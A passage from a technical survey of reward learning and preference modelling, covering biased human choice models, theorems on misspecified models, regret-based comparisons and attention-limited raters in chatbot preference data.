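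Nora's snacks show why a bias can help the learner. Suppose the learner knows that cake gives her 3 points of pleasure and fruit gives her 1, and wants to find h, the number of points to subtract for cake's later harm. A rational person picks cake only if 3 − h is more than 1, which means h is below 2. Nora counts only a quarter of the harm, so she picks cake whenever h is below 8. If the learner knows that h is either 4 or 12, it can tell which from Nora's choice, because she picks cake at 4 and fruit at 12, while a rational person picks fruit in both cases. If h is either 1 or 4, only the rational person's choice is informative, because Nora picks cake in both cases. A bias helps when it moves the threshold for picking cake into the range where the learner is uncertain about h.

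Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where the learner had to infer which of four reward settings a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four settings. The learner's log loss (the average of −log of the probability it gave to the true setting) was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead also merged, except for those who cared a lot about speed, who left the road to overtake. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what the learner would get if it could always narrow the four settings to two and then guessed between them.

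Random mistakes can also help, because the learner can infer from their rate how much two options differ in value. Chan and colleagues prove that in some one-step problems, a learner can identify the right reward function among many by observing a Boltzmann-rational person, but can't narrow down the candidates at all by observing someone who always chooses perfectly. The proof assumes that the learner knows the person's exact choice probabilities, which would take unlimited observations to estimate.

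### Mistaking short-sightedness for a preference

All of these gains depend on the learner having the right model of the bias. Suppose Nora chooses noisily, following the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The harm from cake is 4, but she counts only 1, so cake seems worth 2 to her and fruit 1, and she picks cake 73% of the time. From that rate, a learner that correctly models her as counting a quarter of the harm solves 3 − h/4 − 1 = 1, gets h = 4 and serves fruit. A learner that models her as Boltzmann-rational, and therefore as counting all of it, solves 3 − h − 1 = 1 and gets h = 1, so it values cake at 2 even after the harm and serves cake.

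Chan and colleagues give a similar example on a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off. A simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward because the larger one is out of range. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two are of similar size.

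Across the random environments, treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational did far more harm than the biases themselves. The learner could end up with worse inferences than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Log loss is a harsh measure here because it has no upper limit when a learner is confidently wrong, but confident errors are also what a helper should worry about most. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes a related 2022 theorem by Skalse and Abate. With unlimited data, the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right behaviour only if people take the best action more often than any other, which Nora doesn't do.

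A rough model of the bias may be enough. If the learner assumes that Nora counts any fraction of the harm below one half, it infers that h is above 2 and correctly serves fruit. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still made better inferences than one that used the Boltzmann model. The learner even did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor for a person who looked a fixed number of steps ahead.

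Real people have many biases at once, including some that psychologists have yet to describe, so picking the right type is harder than in these experiments, where each simulated person had only one. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility of training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots learn more from them, but they didn't test it.

### Two theorems about nearly correct models

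No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so it matters how quickly error in the inferred reward grows as the model gets worse. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems about this, one alarming and one reassuring.

In a darts analogy, someone throws darts at an invisible target on a ten-metre wall, and the learner must infer the target's position from where the darts land. The target's position represents the reward function, and the assumed pattern of throws around it represents the choice model.

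Hong and colleagues measure the gap between a real person and the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability in the model, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's.

The worst-case theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance ε above zero. For each combination, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than ε in every state and under every reward function, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The recorded actions are also the ones with the highest probability density for that person, so the theorem doesn't rely on unusual actions.

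Suppose three darts have landed near the left end of the wall, and the learner infers that the target is there. Now imagine a person who throws exactly as the model assumes, except that when the target is at the right end, the probability density of their throws has three extra spikes, exactly where the three darts landed. The spikes can be as tall as the peak around the target and still contain almost no probability, because they are so thin. Measured by KL divergence, this person is nearly identical to the model. But a learner that knew about the spikes would infer from these three darts that the target was at the right end, so the ordinary learner's estimate is off by almost the full width of the wall.

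As stated, the theorem gives a lower bound on the squared error of half the largest squared distance between two candidates. In general, the bound can be at most a quarter of that squared distance, because a guess in the middle of the candidates' range is never off by more than half the range's width. The constant matters little, because the error doesn't shrink as ε does.

The reassuring theorem needs two conditions. One is that a learner with the true choice model would find a single best-fitting reward function. The other is that the person's real policy and the assumed model are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the log-probability of any action against the parameters, the curve bends downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, where c is above zero. Then:

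average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here θ* is the true reward parameters and θ̃ is the inferred ones. The average on the left is over datasets the person might produce. The average on the right is over the states the person visits, and it compares the person with the model only at the true reward.

With unlimited data, the learner picks θ̃ because it fits the behaviour better than θ* does under the assumed model. The improvement in fit can't exceed the KL divergence at θ*, because that divergence measures how far the model's fit at θ* falls short of a perfect one. Strong log-concavity means that if θ* is a distance d from θ̃, its fit is worse by at least (c/2) × d². So (c/2) × d² is at most the divergence, and rearranging gives the bound.

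If a person's darts follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 but land 0.5 to the left of the target on average, and the learner assumes they center on the target, the divergence is 0.125 and c is 1. The squared error is then at most 0.25, so the error is at most 0.5, which is exactly the learner's actual error. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the divergence lowers the maximum error by only about 30%.

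The theorems don't conflict, because the second assumes log-concavity, which excludes the person in the first. As the target moves toward the right end of the wall, that person's probability of hitting one of the recorded spots falls steadily and then jumps, which a log-concave curve cannot do. Averaging over datasets also removes most of the danger, because the spikes hold so little probability that this person would almost never hit those three spots. The first theorem's result depends on choosing the person after seeing the darts.

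The second theorem's bound depends on c, which measures how strongly behaviour responds to values. When the response is weak, c is close to zero and the bound is too loose to be useful. In the earlier length-and-accuracy example, moving weight from one feature to the other didn't change the fit at all, so c is zero and there is no guarantee. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

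### Testing the reassuring theorem

Hong and colleagues then tested whether plausible human biases fit the second theorem better than the first. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could head past lava for a distant goal worth 3, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others discounted the future too steeply. The learner assumed neither bias and inferred the value of the goal from their behavior. The reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence between the simulated person and the learner's model of them, and small divergences led to small errors.

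They also derived limits on the divergence for each bias. For someone who misjudges how actions work, the limit is the size of the misjudgment multiplied by 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)². In the gridworld, with five actions, a goal worth 3 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, this multiplier is 75,000, which makes the limit too loose to be useful, so the experiments are better evidence.

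The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the thrusters' effect or were still learning the game.

To test this with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a simplified version. The players tended to allow too little for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The reward error fell as the human share of the mixture rose.

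This was an easy test because the learner had only one number to infer and the players were the researchers' colleagues at Berkeley. Each model in the series was also closer to the correct one than the model before it, which is seldom true of real improvements. A developer who corrects one bias may leave in place a second bias that the first had been offsetting.

Hong and colleagues' optimism is compatible with Chan and colleagues' bleak results because the biases in the latter could be large. At Nora's true values, the Boltzmann model without short-sightedness gives a 12% chance that she picks cake, while her real rate is 73%. With a divergence this large, the second theorem allows a large error. The theorem also bounds only the error in the reward parameters, not how well a helper performs. Hong and colleagues decided against bounding performance because in some environments a tiny disagreement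 about rewards causes a serious failure.

### Learning the biases from data

The right bias can be hard to identify even in everyday cases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A learner that allows only for random slips can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. A learner that assumes the student is short-sighted might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a helper acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

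Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of choosing one. They trained a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs behaviour. They could then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the output matched what a demonstrator did.

Shah and colleagues still needed assumptions, because any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner was given the true reward function for some of the tasks and could learn the person's biases from those. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

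They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, with 8,000 demonstrations on 14-by-14 grids. When the learner was given some of the rewards, those rewards covered 7,000 of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards.

| Learner | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal demonstrator with Boltzmann noise |
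|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learns biases from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, starts from optimal and adjusts | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning formula | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the demonstrator's biases worked better than either fixed assumption. But the network planned only approximately, which reduced the reward it recovered. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact formula recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% to 89% for the networks that learned biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. However, the formula had an advantage in this comparison because it described the demonstrator correctly. With a noisy demonstrator,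 the same formula recovered only 9%.

The network with no starting assumption recovered almost none of the reward, but it was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 60% to 64% for the other networks. A developer who chose the network that best predicted behaviour would therefore have chosen the one whose inferred rewards were useless.

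*Supervised Reward Inference* trains a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can infer rewards directly from recorded behaviour, without a planner. On the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, the method recovered nearly all of the available reward for every kind of demonstrator. In a simulated robotics task, it learned where an object should go from recordings of an arm that only reached toward the spot and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

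This took a lot of labelled data, typically 1,280 training tasks with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states each. In a harder version, where the recorded arm circled the wrong spot, cutting the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced the result from 78% to 2%. When the labelled states missed regions that the robot later explored, the network sometimes gave high rewards to useless behaviour there.

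The method has no explicit prior, but the choice of training tasks acts as one. As the data grow, its answers approach the average reward function that Bayes' rule would give with those tasks as the prior. The method also relies on people behaving the same way in use as they did in training. The known rewards came from a simulator, and getting them for real people would require first inferring what those people value. As Chan and colleagues point out, that takes an assumption about how people choose.

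### Starting from psychological theories

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people depart from rational choice, but their theories are imprecise and their datasets are usually too small to train a neural network from scratch. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) used the theories to make up for the lack of data.

Bourgin and colleagues studied choices between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $0 to a coin flip that wins or loses $100, though both are worth the same on average. The researchers started from a theory called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which combines a gamble's average payoff with four human tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, paying attention to whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and trying to avoid immediate regret.

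The researchers generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles, used BEAST to predict what share of people would choose each gamble, and trained a network to reproduce those predictions. They then trained the network on real choices in very small steps, so that it kept most of what it had learned from BEAST. The weights it had learned from BEAST therefore served as a prior. They repeated the process for a second contest with about 85,000 pairs and a revised version of BEAST.

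The table shows results from two public prediction contests. The first had just 90 problems, 30 of them for testing. The figures are mean squared errors in the predicted share of people, multiplied by 100.

| Predictor | 2015 contest | 2018 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on human choices | 7.39 | – |
| BEAST alone | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Contest winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Best earlier mix of BEAST and machine learning | 0.70 | – |
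| Network trained on BEAST, then on human choices | 0.53 | 0.48 |

A prediction with an error of 7.39 typically misses the true share by about 27 percentage points, which makes it useless for most purposes, while one with an error of 0.53 misses by about 7 points. Most of that improvement came from the theory, which the human choices then corrected.

To find out how long the advantage lasts, Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems from online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. With 1% of the training data, the network that started from BEAST had a typical error of about 13 points, compared with 20 for one that started from random weights. With all of the data, the two had nearly equal mean squared errors of 0.00945 and 0.00947. As priors usually do, this one helped most when data were scarce and less as they accumulated. Its effect could fade because every new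 choice was direct evidence about what the network had to predict.

Bourgin and colleagues predicted choices, not rewards, but a reward learner could use their network as its choice model and search for the values that make a person's choices most likely. It would still need a way to tell which of the four tendencies are mistakes, since someone who avoids the gamble with the worst possible outcome may be misjudging the odds or may care more about security than money. The network also describes group behavior, with an average of 16 workers per problem, so it may predict an individual's choices poorly.

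### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

People who compare two clips of a robot or a car seldom add up only what happened in each clip, but the usual choice model assumes that they do. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the sum of rewards within each clip, known as the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding toward a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened in it, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

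They proposed that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

V* is the value of a state under perfect play from there on. A clip's regret is V* at its start minus the sum of its partial return and V* at its end. If each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, the starting value is −5. A clip with two steps toward the goal ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip with two steps in the wrong direction ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance.

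Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons always identify the best behaviour if people choose by regret, but not always if they choose by partial return. One failure comes from adding the same number to every reward, which doesn't change the best behaviour when all tasks last equally long, but may when an agent can end a task early. For example, if each step gives a reward of −1, the agent does best by hurrying to the goal. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons of equally long clips by partial return are identical in the two cases, so they can't show which behaviour is best.

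They also collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 Mechanical Turk workers, who watched a delivery van that could reach its destination, hit roadblocks or run into sheep. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better than the partial-return model, but still weakly. It typically gave the worker's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing (log losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The regret model helped most when data were scarce. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, although the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model. Without that part, the partial-return model did worse than driving at random.

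The workers had learned the rules, with every reward in dollars, and Knox and colleagues removed those who misunderstood the task. The regret model assumes that people can recognize a good decision, which is less plausible when they judge something beyond their expertise. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by decisions or by outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the interface. If so, developers could partly choose which model fits by changing what they ask.

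*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner recovers the negative of each action's regret and treats it as a reward. This amounts to the true reward with potential shaping, averaged over each action's possible results. The best behaviour in the original environment stays the same, but regret depends on how that environment works, so the recovered values can mislead if the environment changes.

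*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. Its method, RePO, scores each step of a response by how far it falls short of the best available step, taking into account how the response continued. The paper compared RePO with DPO, a common method that trains a language model directly on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, and with KTO, which uses a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

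With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RePO won 36.6% of length-corrected comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 34.7% for KTO and 23.9% for DPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, KTO scored 63.9, RePO 60.1 and DPO 44.5. RePO and KTO, the two methods based on psychological assumptions, both beat DPO, but neither was consistently better. The training comparisons were synthetic and language models judged the results, so the scores are weak evidence about how people choose.

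Kim and colleagues also tested whether the regret assumption could replace training data. They cut the endings off correct solutions to mathematics problems, labelled the cut versions as worse than the full ones, and added 30,000 such pairs to the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, RePO solved 80.5% of the problems without the extra pairs and 80.3% with them. RePO had little to gain from the pairs because its regret assumption already implied that an unfinished solution is worse than a finished one. DPO solved 77.7% with the pairs, but it is less clear how much they helped, because the paper gives DPO's accuracy without them as 72.6% in one table and 77.3% in another.

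## Comparisons made by raters with limited attention

A person comparing two chatbot answers can see at once which is longer or better formatted. Finding out that one of them gives the wrong drug dose could take half an hour, and the rater may have only two minutes. The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes, but it makes the chance of a mistake depend only on how much the options differ in value, not on how hard the difference is to notice. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing proposes a model that includes both:

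log-odds of preferring A to B = default + attention × (r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards the rater would give after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero or more and can differ from pair to pair. The default covers anything that sways the rater regardless of reward, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. If the default is zero and attention is the same for every pair, the model is Bradley–Terry with all rewards multiplied by a constant.

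The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing better against the cost of gathering information. Attention is 1 divided by the cost per unit of information, so doubling the cost halves attention. Xing uses the theory as motivation because the formula follows from it exactly only in special cases.

### Close calls and hidden differences

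Suppose that raters prefer one of two answers 55% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.2, and that the log-odds equal the reward difference multiplied by the raters' attention. The answers may be close in value, with a reward difference of 0.2 and attention of 1, or the difference may be large but hard to notice, with a reward difference of 4 and attention of 0.05. Raters with full attention would pick the better answer 98% of the time in the second case, but a Bradley–Terry learner estimates a difference of 0.2 in both. This matters because choosing the worse answer does little harm when the two are close, but in the second case the worse answer could recommend a dangerous dose.

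Raters may also default to familiar formats. If this preference is equally strong in every comparison, a Bradley–Terry reward model fits their choices perfectly while treating the familiar format as part of the reward, so checking the fit won't reveal the problem. The model then ranks a worse answer higher whenever the preference for its format outweighs the difference in quality that raters noticed.

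### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when there are no defaults and most raters are right about every pair. In an example from Xing, three items, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose they are answers to a tax question. B and C use the same method, but C has an obvious slip in its last line, so raters easily see that B is better than C. A uses a different and better method, which takes work to check.

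| Pair | True reward difference | Attention | Raters who pick the better answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The best-fitting rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first. When raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 and B wins 40 + 88 = 128. B wins more in total because raters can so easily see its advantage over C. More labels would not help, since these percentages are the exact long-run rates.

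The ranking also depends on which pairs the developers chose to collect. Without the comparisons of A and C, the fitted rewards are 2.4 for A and 2.0 for B, which is the right order. Without the comparisons of A and B, the fitted rewards are 0.4 for A and 2.0 for B, which reverses it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data is as close to the true preference rates as any Bradley–Terry model can get, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

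### What labels cannot separate

A learner given the amount of attention raters paid to each pair could recover the right ranking, but that amount can't be inferred from the labels. For any rewards, even ones that rank C first, and any levels of attention, the model predicts every preference rate exactly if the default for each pair equals the observed log-odds minus attention × reward difference. Choosing defaults freely therefore lets any reward function fit the data, just as choosing a planner freely let any reward function explain Nora's snacks.

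If defaults are ruled out, the rewards must agree with the majority on every pair, but the labels still don't determine their sizes. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit the tax example just as well as 2, 1 and 0 do, if attention is about 0.004 in both of A's comparisons. A prior can favor one of these explanations, but if the prior is wrong, no number of labels collected in the same way would correct it.

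Low attention increases the number of labels a learner needs, even when the learner is given the exact attention level. Halving attention roughly halves the distance between the expected split and 50%, but the random error in an observed split shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the learner needs about four times as many. For at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong answer in a pair, Xing's formula gives a minimum of 21 labels when attention × reward difference is 0.4, 82 when it is 0.2, and 325 when it is 0.1.

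Limited attention undermines a common way of choosing which pairs to label. In the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative when the two options are almost evenly matched, so developers may send such pairs to more raters. But if the split is even because nobody noticed the difference, the extra labels are nearly random. Better checking tools, or explanations that direct a rater's attention, could help far more, since doubling attention helps as much as quadrupling the number of labels.

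### Cycles in chatbot votes

If each item has a single score, log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. In the tax example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so they should be 2.4 for A over C, but they are only 0.4. Mismatches like this are called cyclic, because the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A don't sum to zero. Preferences can be cyclic in this sense even when the items have a consistent ranking, as they do here, with A preferred to B and B to C, and A also preferred to C.

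Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, the data covered 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained. Chance alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and would leave at least 4.2% unexplained less than 1% of the time. When Xing instead counted ties as half a win for each model, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06).

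A single score for each model does not fit these results, but they are weak evidence that raters were inattentive. The votes combine many prompts and many people, and Dong, Yu and Poupart point out that pooling people with different values can create cycles by itself. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, each rater is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one.

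Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used a larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes to find out which pairs break the rule. Near-copies had more lopsided results than their scores imply. They argue that limited attention would have the opposite effect, making results more even between models that are hard to tell apart. The log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 times for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

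Their explanation is that near-copies share most features, so a vote between them depends on the few that differ. Near-copies also tied more often, and the multiplier for versions of the same model fell from 1.37 to 1.21 when the analysis included ties.

This result is evidence against the idea that similar answers get less attention, but Xing's formula can still fit it. Differences between near-copies may be easier to spot side by side, as with B and C in the tax example. The formula's weakness is that attention can take any value for each pair, so it would have fitted the opposite result just as well.

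### Why a single score can still predict better

Giving each item a single score assumes that preferences are never cyclic, but it lets every comparison involving an item help estimate all its other matchups. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) compare a learner that estimates every pair separately with one that pools comparisons by assuming a single score per item, in a setting where that assumption is true. With 100 responses and 100 labels per pair, their formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that the separate estimates are all within 25 percentage points of the truth and the pooled estimates are all within 4. The advantage of pooling grows roughly with the square root of the number of responses.

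The calculation is limited because it compares guarantees, not actual errors, and assumes there are no preference cycles, which would make a single score wrong. A neural network that predicts preferences directly would also share information between pairs.

By a rough calculation from Xing's figures, the single-score assumption adds about 0.0013 bits of prediction error per comparison, after a correction for sampling noise. Scoring 32 models requires estimating 31 numbers, since only differences between scores matter, while estimating 74 pairs separately requires 74. By a standard approximation, estimating the 43 extra numbers from 15,001 votes would add about 0.0021 bits of error per comparison. The single-score assumption is therefore wrong but still predicts better than separate estimates, which would do better only above about 24,000 votes.

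The results from Bakshi and colleagues are consistent with this. Allowing for circular preferences hardly improved predictions on held-out votes. A much smaller correction, which adds four to six parameters for ties and for how similar two models are, did improve them. It roughly halved the error in the odds between related models but barely changed the leaderboard. On newly released models, its gains in head-to-head odds were too small to confirm.

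The average error can be small even when the error on a particular pair is serious. Arena also scores whole models, while a reward model scores individual answers, so neither analysis measures how often uneven attention reverses the ranking of two answers to the same question.

Developers can also make the single-score assumption true by design. Pukdee and colleagues show that it holds if the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently from separate sources for each prompt. An answer's score is then the log of the ratio between its probability under the "good" source and its probability under the "bad" one. The data are consistent with a single score, but what that score measures depends on how the developers chose the sources.

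### What response times and gaze add

Labels alone can't distinguish pairs that are close from pairs whose difference is hidden, so Xing looked at other measurements. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference because they set the angles, and they recorded response times and eye movements.

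People's accuracy varied widely, even when the difference between the bars was the same. When one bar was better by a single step, the least sensitive participant chose correctly an estimated 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%, based on the fitted curves. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much better. People took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

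People tended to choose the bar they looked at longer, much as they tend to choose a default. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 71%. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning toward it.

In the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option, and it builds up faster when the difference in reward between the options is larger. *ResponseRank* uses this model to justify treating fast choices as strong preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, under the same model, choices and response times together give a signal proportional to the reward difference. Labels alone don't always let a learner adapt to a new kind of rater.

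Response times still can't reveal a difference that the rater never noticed. A quick choice on an evenly split pair suggests skimming, but a slow one could mean either that the answers are close or that the rater read carefully and still missed an error. The bars also had no hidden flaws for raters to miss. Testing the idea on chatbot answers would require new data because the standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

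### Treating errors as random

A more common remedy is to change the training loss so that a few wrong labels do less damage. One such change is label smoothing, which *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes for DPO. It assumes that some fraction ε of labels are reversed:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss(label) + ε × loss(reversed label)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that tries to cancel the errors instead:

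debiased loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Smoothing and debiasing have opposite effects. Suppose that 88% of raters prefer B to C and ε is 10%. Smoothing trains the model toward 80%, which keeps it from becoming too confident. Debiasing trains it toward 98%, on the assumption that random errors have made the preference look weaker than it is.

Neither smoothing nor debiasing corrects the ranking in the tax example. Smoothing multiplies every pair's distance from 50% by 0.8, and debiasing multiplies it by 1.25. Since the factor is the same for all pairs, B keeps its lead in total wins. The hidden difference that raters noticed 55% of the time becomes 54% with smoothing and about 56% with debiasing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that an ε between 5% and 20% covers most real annotation noise, but raters in the tax example pick the worse answer 40% of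 the time in two pairs and 12% in the third, so no single rate fits all three.

Newer methods relax the assumption of a single error rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows for one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 regardless of quality. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the error rate vary from example to example. This is closer to Xing's model, but it requires some assumption about which examples are more likely to be mislabeled, because the labels don't show this.

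*PORT* (2026) describes other methods that remove suspicious pairs or give them less weight. These methods could make the problem of hidden differences worse, because if most raters miss a wrong dose, the labels from the few who caught it look like mistakes.

### Crediting the moments a rater noticed

Raters also pay more attention to some parts of an option than others. A rater who compares two clips of a robot gives one judgment about dozens of moments, and many reward functions would explain that judgment. In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) assume that raters focus on the moments that best summarize what happened. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, estimates which moments those are with a world model, a neural network trained to predict what happens next.

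The network gives each earlier moment a weight when it makes a prediction. Hindsight PRIOR multiplies these weights by the clip's total predicted reward to get a target for each moment, then adds a penalty for rewards that differ from their targets. If a clip has a total predicted reward of 8 and one moment has 70% of the weight, that moment's target is 5.6. The penalty acts as a prior on how reward is spread over time, and the comparisons still determine which clip should have more total reward.

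*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf's earlier paper (2022), describes an early version of the method that learned a small grid task from 40 comparisons, while an existing method, PEBBLE, needed 96. In the 2024 tests on simulated robots, Hindsight PRIOR reached an 80% success rate with as little as half the feedback that earlier methods needed. It collected 20% more reward on average in one group of tasks and 15% more in another. In a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with perfect labels. Spreading the reward evenly over all moments gave results similar to PEBBLE's, so it mattered which moments received more reward.

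These savings provide little evidence about human attention, because no humans took part. A program compared the clips by adding up the true rewards, so it weighted every moment equally. The prior must have helped because, in these tasks, the moments that predict the future are also the ones that matter for reward. With real raters, the method could do better or worse, depending on whether they notice the moments that the world model identifies as important. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different moments important.

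Later methods use other information to identify the moments that shaped a rater's preference. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expert demonstrations to decide which moments count most, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the weighted sum of rewards. This assumes that raters care about the moments that matter in expert behaviour. *PRIMT* (2025) adds artificial clips and a loss meant to isolate what caused the preference. Its learned rewards tracked task progress more closely than those of an earlier method.

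For text, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model an estimate of how long a reader would look at each word. Since people also take in nearby words, the method spreads each estimate over neighbouring words and learns how far to spread it in each direction. In its most accurate setting, the spread was more than four times as wide to the right as to the left. Similarly, people reading English take in about 15 letters to the right of where they are looking and 4 to the left.

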